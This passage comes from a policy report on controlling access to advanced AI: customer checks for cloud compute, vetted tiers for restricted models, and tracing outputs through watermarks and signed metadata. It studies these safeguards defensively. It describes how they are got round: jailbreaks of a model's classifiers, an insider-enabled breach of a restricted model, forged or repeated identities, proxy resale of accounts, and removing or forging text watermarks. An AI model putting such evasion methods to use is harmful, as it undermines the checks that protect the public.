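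Foreign cloud providers are a problem for any national scheme, as INF Tech's deal shows. The United States can still influence them because they want American chips, and the new rule relies on this. Telepolis describes the best Chinese alternatives as slower and less energy-efficient, which gives Chinese customers a reason to keep seeking Nvidia chips. The United States will have less influence if those alternatives improve or if foreign providers can get enough smuggled chips.

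Resellers can make it hard for a provider to know who is using its chips. A cloud company might rent 5,000 chips to a respectable local firm, which sublets them to someone the cloud company has never heard of. The BIS rule counts such indirect access, but the data centre has to discover it first. Egan and Heim would require providers to ask about subletting, though a dishonest customer can lie. Usage patterns may help reveal it, for example if a firm that claims to serve a small local market suddenly uses its whole cluster for weeks of training.

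Nvidia has told customers that it won't sell to buyers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, which cites CNBC. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could still rent 50,000 of them to Chinese companies without breaking Nvidia's rule, more than 60 times the number at which the BIS licence requirement begins.

### Splitting and shell companies

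Banks have already had to deal with customers who split their business to stay below a threshold. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began spreading the money over several days or accounts. This is called structuring, and the US government made it a crime.

Providers could detect structuring by comparing their customer lists, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. Egan and Heim propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. They also note that US authorities have allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks, which could serve as a precedent. They would also have the government collect figures every six months on how much computing power each region rents below the threshold. A sudden rise in one country might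 show that developers there had started splitting their work.

A shared list helps only if the same customer appears under the same name. Someone who registers a separate company for each of twenty providers would produce no matches unless the list also included the people behind the companies. Setting up such companies has been fairly easy.

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in *Global Shell Games* (2012), a field experiment on firms that register companies for other people. Their team posed as customers who wanted an anonymous company and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Some of the invented customers looked harmless, and others had the profile of a corrupt official or a terrorist financier. International standards require the firms to identify their customers, but 48% of the replies didn't ask for proper identification,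 and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

These are percentages of the replies, and many firms never answered. Still, if each firm that replies has a 22% chance of requiring no documents, someone who receives ten replies has a 92% chance of finding at least one such firm. Telling the firms about the rules didn't make them more careful, but offering them extra money to avoid identification made them less careful.

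A cloud company negotiating a contract for hundreds of millions of dollars has more time and reason to investigate its customer than a firm selling a company registration by email. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers adopt the stricter checks banks use for risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's owners. Providers could afford this for a few dozen customers but not for thousands. Egan and Heim add that government investigators could make spot checks.

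They also hoped that a new US register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would make it easier to identify who owns shell companies. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register. The definition of a beneficial owner also lets some owners go unreported. If five associates each own 20% of a company, all are below the 25% threshold, and the company would have to name them only if they exercised substantial control.

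### Privacy, cost and international adoption

Heim and Egan argue that the scheme would not require customers to give up privacy, because cloud companies already collect usage data for billing. They do collect it, but customers may still object if a provider uses the data to judge them and reports them to a government. Foreign companies and public bodies have particular reason to worry when the provider and the government are both American. Provider staff would also hold information valuable to spies, including the home addresses and identity numbers of the people who run leading AI companies.

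The cost of checking customers depends mainly on the threshold. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but banks have to check nearly everyone. At 10²⁶ operations, a cloud provider might have only a few customers to investigate, each paying hundreds of millions of dollars. At the new BIS threshold, a customer renting about 750 H100s could need checking, which would cost that customer roughly $33 million a year in rent at Heim and Egan's 2023 price. Lowering the threshold as training gets cheaper would subject more customers of this size to checks, and later more universities and small companies.

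Rules requiring these checks also need to be enforced. Egan and Heim recall that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. They recommend substantial fines for deliberate violations and rewards for employees who report them. The government would need its own technical staff to notice when a provider wasn't doing the checks properly.

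For the longer term, they want an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them. Banks then examine customers from those countries more closely. If every major cloud market adopted similar checks, a customer refused in one country would gain less by trying another. But cloud companies may not follow such standards consistently. Company-formation firms were already subject to the task force's standards when many of them failed to ask for identification in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's study.

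Egan and Heim preferred to persuade other countries first and threaten to withhold chips only if that failed. In 2023 they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers because it could drive those customers to other suppliers and encourage China to develop its own chips faster. The 2026 rule still allows rentals below the threshold and licensed ones above it, but it relies much more on pressure. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department says it may respond with import restrictions and additions to the Entity List if countries tolerate evasion.

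## Checking who uses a model

Someone who only wants to use a finished model needs an account, not thousands of rented chips. The company that runs the model can check who holds that account and, unlike a cloud company, can read the requests. It can therefore offer the same model on different terms to different people, which developers call trusted or tiered access. The model refuses dangerous requests from ordinary users, but refuses less for people who prove who they are and why they need more.

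### Why vetting might allow stricter safeguards

Suppose a bank's security team finds a flaw in its payment software and asks a model to write a program that exploits it, to learn how serious the flaw is. A thief could make the same request. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish the two, so the developer must either refuse both or help both.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, both present vetting as a way to make safeguards strict without shutting out researchers who have a real need for dangerous capabilities. Those researchers would get access by a separate route, and the safeguards would apply to everyone else.

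How well this works depends on how often vetting rejects legitimate users and how often it admits criminals. Suppose 9,900 security professionals and 100 criminals each ask for an exploit. Refusing everyone would stop all the criminals but also deny help to all the professionals. If vetting admits 90% of the professionals and 5% of the criminals, the model helps 8,910 professionals and five criminals, and the other 990 professionals are refused. Helping five criminals may be tolerable for ordinary hacking, which many people can already do, but it would not be for a virus that could start a pandemic. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives these two error rates in its description of its programme.

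### From the identity check to withdrawal

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, describes how AI companies could apply a bank's KYC checks to their users. The existing programmes follow most of the same steps.

To verify an individual's identity, Anthropic first asks for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs (*Identity verification on Claude*). The applicant may also have to take a live selfie as a liveness check, which is meant to establish that a real person is in front of the camera and not a picture of one. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images.

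An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its work. The person applying must have the authority to do so. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. This requirement would stop an advertising agency that wants help with viruses, but it is less useful against a dishonest employee of a real virology institute.

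Applicants for riskier work need evidence that somebody else can confirm. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* accepts, for example, a security firm's recent credit for discovering a catalogued software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent contract, test report or client reference. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The one-year rule excludes newly created shell companies, but not older ones that an applicant has bought.

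Approved users still face limits. Some tiers cap the number of users, and every tier of Anthropic's programme prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data. OpenAI keeps the extra capabilities off until an approved user turns them on.

Monitoring continues after customers gain access. Anthropic normally keeps prompts and answers from its most restricted models for 30 days to look for misuse, with exceptions for some customers. OpenAI's biology customers must appoint someone to watch for insider threats and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

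Both companies can withdraw access at any time. Meta could not do this after it sent LLaMA's weights to an applicant. But withdrawing access only stops future requests, and the user keeps every answer already saved.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and soon added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. Anthropic's programme had one level of access until October, when the company split it into three.

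The table describes both as of late 2026, based on help pages from OpenAI and Anthropic. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware | The strongest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards |
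| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on general models, including Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber for penetration testing and writing exploits | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Fewer interruptions in defensive work | Individual approval covers one person |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and writing exploits | 75 users |
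| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 users, and the US government takes part in the review |

By 3 September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for defenders such as water utilities and local banks that can't afford large security teams.

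Many more organisations benefit from restricted models without being given access to them. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes partners such as IBM and Accenture that use the company's restricted models on behalf of their own customers and pass on the results. Anthropic allows a similar service if the staff of the firm providing it review everything before the customer sees it. It doesn't yet accept products in which the customer can write prompts, since anyone could then reach the restricted model through the product.

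### One model under two names

Anthropic took tiered access furthest in June 2026, when it released one model as two products. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and limited Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted defenders and infrastructure companies. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described Mythos as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same relationship between the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

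Fable's safeguards are classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When they detected one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and conceded that some of the flagged requests were harmless. The rate varies widely between users. A novelist might never trigger the classifiers, while a biologist would trigger them constantly, because Anthropic had set them to catch most requests about biology and chemistry.

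Selling one model in two forms is economical, but it leaves the dangerous capabilities inside a product that anyone can buy, with only the classifiers to block their use. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and didn't find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

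Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, the government had become concerned after researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. It later restored access and said an improved classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

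The shutdown showed a practical limit of these checks. Anthropic asks for identity documents only in certain situations, so it couldn't suddenly sort all its customers by citizenship. A government that wants a developer to exclude a particular group at short notice has to make sure the developer has already collected the necessary information from many people who have done nothing wrong.

### Access for biologists

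In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for the life sciences, to selected organisations. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI looks for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health and have strong security. A separate tier gives vetted institutions access to its general models for biology, and a programme called Rosalind Biodefense sponsors selected developers of defences against biological threats.

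Anthropic's experience is a fair test of the argument for vetting, and the result was mixed. Anthropic launched Fable in June with strict biology safeguards and planned to give some researchers access to a less restricted version within weeks. In late August, it was still blocking professional questions about biology and drug development on Fable and had just enrolled the first participants in its access programme. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by roughly 85%, but that the programme was still invitation-only in September. By late November, life scientists could apply.

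Researchers could use the Opus models in the meantime, but they waited months for the exception meant to make the strict rule bearable. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can hinder beneficial research. Vetting lets a developer tighten its safeguards without shutting out researchers only if it has enough staff to review applications when the safeguards take effect. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks but says reviews currently take longer because of high demand.

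### The Mythos Preview breach

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5 and which the company considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic gave the model to about 40 companies so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord also gained access to it.

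*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices and guessed the model's online location. Its members had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but they still had access two weeks later. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

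Anthropic had restricted the model to selected companies, but an insider at a supplier helped the group get access without false identity documents. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

If 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one will is 86%. For a single organisation with 75 users, the limit in Anthropic's Red Team tier, the chance is about 7%. Low caps on users per organisation therefore help, but a programme that admits hundreds of organisations loses much of the benefit. Anthropic raised the number of organisations with access to Mythos to about 200 in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional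 Groups* (2026).

Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group could break in, China must already have done so. That is a guess, but a developer would be wise to plan for that possibility.

Anthropic now requires organisations in its two upper tiers to use company accounts and devices, run background checks and restrict outgoing network traffic. These rules address the kind of weakness the Discord group exploited. But the organisations themselves attest that they follow the rules, so Anthropic still depends partly on their honesty and competence.

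### Forged documents and repeated attempts

Generative AI makes the first step of vetting easier to defeat. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, found that AI can mass-produce convincing driving licences and bank statements. It can also help build synthetic identities, which mix stolen personal details with invented ones. The study advises banks to update their customer checks to deal with deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that imitate a person. A live selfie is harder to fake than a photograph of a passport, but a good enough deepfake could still pass as one.

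Arnold studied how countries such as North Korea evade financial sanctions, mainly through interviews and published reports. The study is good evidence that tools for evading sanctions exist and that hostile states use them. It doesn't measure how often forged documents get past an AI company's checks.

Even a check that catches most forgeries can fail against someone who keeps trying. The table gives the chance that at least one false identity passes.

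| Chance of passing per identity | 1 identity | 20 identities | 100 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

A check that rejects nine forgeries out of ten sounds respectable, yet an attacker with twenty of them will probably get in.

These figures depend on the attempts being independent, and a provider can do a lot to prevent that. If the same face, device or payment card appears under two names, it can reject both applications and look again at earlier ones. It can also make attempts slower and more expensive. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms a sign-in, before they can begin the identity check. According to its troubleshooting page, OpenAI doesn't reveal the details behind a rejection, so a forger learns little from each failure.

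Anthropic lets people retake a bad photograph because most failed checks have an innocent cause. Applicants rejected for its cybersecurity programme can reapply after seven days. One person would need at least 19 weeks to apply twenty times, but a group with twenty false identities could submit all twenty applications at once.

A second, different check helps more than waiting times. If a forger has a 10% chance of passing the identity check and a separate 10% chance of passing off a false professional record, the chance of doing both is 1%, and the chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts is only 18%. The second check helps more in the upper tiers, where applicants need evidence from public registers or professional bodies, than in the lower tiers, where an individual's description of their work is harder to confirm.

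These checks don't stop someone who applies honestly with a genuine passport and then lends out the account. Arnold expects sanctions evaders to keep using human intermediaries even as AI makes their work faster, and people who want restricted models could do the same.

A provider's verification system can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access for the affected individual users of Daybreak Blue and asked them to apply again. It called this its own error, but didn't say in its explanation how many people were affected or what the fault was.

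### Resold and shared accounts

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but resellers make money by letting other people use it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 joint advisory from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes this market. It lists several ways to reach American models from a country where their providers don't offer them.

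"Transfer stations" are proxy resellers, services that pass customers' requests to an AI provider through accounts the reseller controls. The provider sees the reseller's details but not the customer's name. Suppose a reseller spreads 1,000 customers over 50 accounts, so that each account carries requests from 20 people. If the provider closes an account, the reseller can move those 20 customers to the other accounts within minutes. The advisory describes distillation operations that switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one.

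Aggregators offer models from many developers through one service and one bill, which many programmers find convenient and is usually legal. But some aggregators automatically hide information about the user, so the AI provider can't tell a student in Ohio from a distillation team in Shanghai. A provider can insist on doing its own check of the user before unlocking anything sensitive. Anthropic does this in its cybersecurity programme, where users of outside platforms must link their accounts and apply through Anthropic's portal.

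Some companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A subscription usually has a flat price up to a usage limit, so sharing it makes each answer cheaper. The advisory recommends comparing usage with the type of subscription and looking for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. An honest programmer who runs several AI agents overnight may show a similar pattern, so such usage is a better reason to question a customer than to close the account.

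Conversation logs could be more valuable to a distiller than any of these accounts. A proxy reseller handles every request and answer and can keep copies to sell. An AI developer that bought the logs would get training data without sending the provider any requests. The logs would also come from many people doing real work, so they wouldn't look as repetitive as those from a collection campaign. Closing the reseller's accounts would stop it from collecting more logs but wouldn't recover those it had already sold.

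Trusted-access programmes take some precautions against resale. OpenAI forbids it in Daybreak, and Anthropic removes organisations that serve customers without permission. Security keys and short-lived passwords for software protect approved users from thieves, but a user who wants to resell access can sign in and pass on other people's requests. OpenAI has a stronger measure for GPT-6 Cyber, which accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. A reseller would have to send its traffic through the approved company's network, where someone might notice it.

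Most distillers don't need these restricted tiers, though. They can learn a great deal from the ordinary model, which most customers can use without showing an identity document. If companies checked every customer, the reseller in the example would need 50 identities instead of 50 email addresses. That would raise its costs, but it could still pay people to open accounts, and millions of honest users would have to hand over their passports. Looking for unusual patterns of use burdens those users less. The agencies also want AI companies, cloud providers and aggregators to compare what they find, because distillers deliberately divide their work among several of them.

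### Privacy and the people left out

When Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, some users worried about what would happen to their data, TechRadar reported. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its safety and legal obligations, doesn't train models on it, and doesn't copy the images from Persona's systems. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* says Anthropic's July privacy policy also covers facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face that some laws treat as biometric data.

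Promises about how identity data will be used don't prevent its theft. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to prove their age. Theft of face data is harder to remedy than theft of a password, because people can't replace their faces. A provider that wants to catch the same face under several names has to keep records of faces, so this check conflicts with protecting users' data from theft.

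BlueDot Impact raises a further concern about linking a verified name to everything its owner has asked. Some people use a chatbot as a therapist, and their conversations may be far more sensitive than a passport number. The best reply, which BlueDot Impact also gives, is that therapy doesn't require dangerous capabilities. A company can therefore limit identity checks to people who want help with exploits or viruses. For businesses with confidential data, Anthropic is developing a system that would run its automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

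Vetting also excludes people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals apply for its upper tiers. An independent researcher who writes exploits to test software may be as skilled as the staff of a large security firm, but will have trouble getting the same tools. Anthropic refuses temporary paper documents and digital identity cards, the only identification some people have. At OpenAI, an individual user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account.

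The companies can reply that individuals do have access to the defensive tiers, that rejected applicants keep the ordinary models, and that small organisations can hire an approved partner. Hiring a partner may be enough for a water utility, which mostly needs somebody to find and repair its weaknesses, but it helps an independent researcher much less. The companies could admit more of these researchers, without giving them unrestricted access, by accepting recommendations from established institutions or by offering supervised sessions on company machines. Either option would take more staff time than an automated check.

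### When open-weight models catch up

Anyone a company rejects can download an open-weight model and run it without showing ID. If the open model is just as good at the dangerous task, vetting only inconveniences people who obey the rules.

The objection is weaker while restricted models are clearly better, but their lead may be short. On one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, and Mythos 5.2 then scored 76.3%. Users of an equally capable open-weight model could remove its safeguards.

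Vetting is therefore most useful for giving defenders the kind of head start that Pilz and colleagues recommend. By April, Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and attackers with a later open model won't be able to exploit those in an updated copy. OpenAI also describes the defenders' advantage as temporary, and it wants defenders to use its $1 billion in subsidised access within six months. Pilz and colleagues warn that a head start may be worth less in biology.

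## Tracing an output to the model that made it

Vetting controls who may use a model, but the model's outputs can spread without any record of the account that requested them. An investigator who wants to know which model wrote a phishing email, for example, can look for a watermark that the provider added during generation. Images and other files may also contain signed metadata or traces that the model left unintentionally.

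Tracing happens after the model has already helped someone, so it can't prevent that help. But a provider can learn from it that its safeguards failed, the police can learn which company to ask for account records, and it can discourage people who expect to be caught. Tracing also requires an output to examine. Fraud and propaganda reach the public, but someone who privately follows a model's laboratory instructions may leave nothing to test until the police seize a computer.

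### The green-list watermark

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program then draws one at random. Often several tokens would do equally well, such as "big" and "large", and a text watermark uses this freedom. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple way to do it. Before each token, the program:

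1. computes a hash of the previous token and uses it to start a random number generator
2. uses the generator to divide the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list
3. adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, then converts the scores into probabilities
4. draws the next token as usual.

Step 3 multiplies the weight of each green token by *e*^δ, which is about 7.4 if δ is 2. If a green word and a red word were equally likely before this step, the program now picks the green one 88% of the time. But "Barack" is nearly always followed by "Obama". If "Obama" is red and its probability was 99.9%, the step lowers it to no less than 99.3%, so the watermark rarely forces a strange word into the text.

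Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A person who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far a text departs from that:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

*T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G* is how many of them are green, and γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. Chance alone would produce about γ*T* green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count under chance, so *z* is the number of standard deviations by which *G* exceeds γ*T*.

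Suppose each word is one token, half the vocabulary is green, and 130 words in a 200-word text are green. The number expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so *z* is 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. In a 50-word text, the same 65% share gives a *z* of only about 2.1.

| Words | Green words at 65% | Expected by chance | *z* | Unmarked texts that would score this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
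| 50 | 32.5 | 25 | 2.12 | 1 in 59 |
| 100 | 65 | 50 | 3.00 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.24 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 200 | 6.00 | 1 in a billion |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text if *z* is above 4. If 65% of its words are green, a text needs at least 178 words to reach that score. The false positive rate is about 3 in 100,000, so a social network that checked ten million human-written posts a day would wrongly flag about 300 of them. Repetition can raise this rate, because a person who keeps using one phrase may hit the same green word every time. Counting each repeated phrase only once fixes this.

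Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the watermark on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, written by a model with 1.3 billion parameters. On average, 159.5 tokens were green, and the test detected 98.4% of the passages. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words, for instance because it was reciting text it had memorised. The test detected every passage in the three quarters of the sample where the model had the most choice.

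Code also leaves little freedom in choosing the next symbol, since the first few symbols of a standard loop largely determine the rest. A program that exploits a software flaw would therefore probably carry a weaker mark than a phishing email of the same length.

### SynthID

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the green list with a tournament. The program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give every candidate for the next token a random score of 0 or 1. In the simplest version, it draws two candidates using the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or either one if they tie. The full version adds more rounds with new scores.

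If the two candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time in unmarked text. A detector with the key recalculates the scores and checks whether their average is suspiciously high. If both candidates are the same word, the text gains no mark, so SynthID also works poorly where the model has little choice of words.

SynthID has a mode that preserves the model's probability for each word, when averaged over all possible keys. The green list doesn't have this property. Google DeepMind compared nearly 20 million marked and unmarked answers from its Gemini models and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings.

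Google uses the SynthID family of watermarks for text, photos, audio and video, according to United Nations University. In August 2026 Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for new Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that the watermark has no practical effect on quality. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* points out that customers can't switch it off.

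Commercial AI detectors don't have Anthropic's key, so they look for typical phrasing instead. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic offers its own detector to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some businesses, and plans to widen access. Limiting access improves security, because someone who could test texts freely could keep editing one until the mark disappeared. But it also means that most people can't check a result themselves and have to trust the company.

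In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm Claude's watermark without the key. The test asks a model to copy a sentence containing certain digits and to finish it with one of four fruits. A watermark should make the model favour different fruits after different digits. The test detected the watermark in an open model that Desyatirikov had watermarked, but ten versions found no sign of one in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

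One possible explanation is that SynthID does not mark a sequence of tokens when it repeats. If the software also counts sequences in the user's prompt, text that the model copies from the prompt carries no mark, and this is the text used in the test.

A redesigned test found a shift in Fable's choices that was absent from two Claude models then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others, so Desyatirikov called the result inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed a shift of about the same size. Anthropic later added the watermark to the two other Claude models, and one of them then showed a similar shift without refusing any requests. This makes a watermark the more likely explanation, but an outsider still can't be sure.

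### Signed provenance metadata

Image and document files can carry a record of their origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the main standard for these records. Under it, a program that creates a file notes what made the file and how, adds a hash of the content, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use the matching certificate to check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since. Editing programs that support the standard can add their own signed entries, which builds a history of the file.

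Anthropic attaches these records to supported files that Claude generates, including PNG, JPG and SVG images, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic To Watermark Text And Files Generated By Claude AI* (2026). Google also uses the standard for AI-generated images, as Canakci (2026) notes in *Anthropic to embed hidden watermarks in Claude AI content*.

A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a high *z*, because it has almost no chance of appearing by accident. But the record is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without it, as The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is watermarking text generated by Claude AI* (2026) explains, and many websites discard metadata when they compress uploads. A missing record therefore proves nothing, especially since most ordinary photographs never had one. A provider can also put a watermark in the image itself and use it to look up the lost record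 in a database.

A valid signature can also be attached to false information if the device signs in error. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

### Editing and paraphrase

A text watermark survives copying and pasting, but every edit weakens it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated the effect for a strict version of their scheme that never uses red tokens. If an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in a 1,000-token text, up to 400 can turn red, because each token also determines the list for the next one. That leaves at least 600 green tokens and a *z* of at least 6.3, still well above the threshold. Removing the mark would require changing roughly a quarter of the text.

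The milder version used in practice starts with a lower score, so it takes fewer edits to hide. The 200-word text with 130 green words starts at 4.24, and replacing about six words at random would bring its expected score below 4. A text of 1,000 words with the same green share would need about 350 replacements. Mixing in other writing also lowers the score. If someone pastes the 200 marked words into 800 human-written ones, the whole text scores only 1.9. A detector can check shorter stretches separately, but each extra check adds another chance of a false positive.

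*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) proposes one fixed green list for the whole text. An edit then spoils only the word it changes, and the paper proves that this makes the mark twice as robust to editing. But the provider's model will overuse the same words in everything it writes, so an outsider with enough samples could work out the list.

Paraphrasing by another model is a much bigger problem because it replaces most of the original word choices at once. Anthropic concedes that heavy rewriting can make its watermark undetectable (Axios, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, 2026). Someone who wants to hide a text's origin can use a model that doesn't watermark its output to rewrite it for almost nothing.

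### The impossibility results

Two mathematical results from 2023 suggest that better engineering can't fully solve this. Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on any detector that has to tell machine-written text from human writing:

*A* ≤ ½ + *D* − *D*²/2

*A* is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. *D* measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If *D* is 0.1, *A* can't exceed 0.595, little better than tossing a coin. Sadasivan and colleagues expect *D* to shrink as models get better at imitating people.

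Chakraborty and colleagues replied that *D* depends on how much text the detector is given. A small difference per sentence adds up over a long document or many posts from one account, just as *z* grows with the length of the text. A watermark also increases *D* for anyone who holds the key. The limit is therefore a serious problem for short texts and for watermarked text after a good paraphrase, but it doesn't rule out watermarking in general.

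In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove a watermark while keeping the answer good. They assume that the attacker can judge whether an answer is still good and can make small random changes that often keep it good, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to almost any other. The attacker keeps making changes and rejects those that harm the answer, until the text is practically a random choice among all good answers. Most good answers must be unmarked, or the watermark would constantly flag innocent people, so the final text is probably unmarked too. The attacker doesn't need the key or a model as capable as the one that wrote the text.

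This rules out what Zhang and colleagues call strong watermarks, which nobody could remove without making the text clearly worse. Weaker watermarks that survive a particular set of edits are still possible. An attacker may need many rounds of changes, which takes more work than a single paraphrase.

How well the assumptions hold depends on the task. A criminal can run an altered hacking program to see whether it still works. Someone who alters instructions for growing a virus might need a laboratory or expert knowledge to check that they are still correct, and may have used the model to avoid needing either. But that person could leave the text unaltered and never publish it.

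### Forged marks

A mark can also point to the wrong source. Someone who asks Claude to proofread their own essay may get it back marked. In a statement quoted by CMOtech UK, Anthropic says a mark shows only that Claude "was likely involved with the content at some point".

Deliberate forgery is more worrying, because it could make one company's model appear to have produced another's output. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported in 2024 that an attacker could learn enough about several leading text watermarks to forge or remove them for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%. They tested schemes from research papers, so the figure doesn't show how well Claude's or Gemini's watermark would resist such attacks.

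An attacker can forge a model's output without learning anything about its watermark, by editing text that already carries it. If a mark survives when 50 words are replaced, it also survives when someone inserts a single "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence. Making a mark more robust to editing makes this problem worse. A digital signature on a file doesn't have this weakness, because after any change the content no longer matches the signed hash.

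If a watermark links a text to a provider's model, a provider that stores its outputs could search them for that text. A match would confirm that the model produced the text and might also help identify the account that requested it. If there is no match, someone may have forged the watermark, or the provider may have deleted the record.

### Unintentional traces in images

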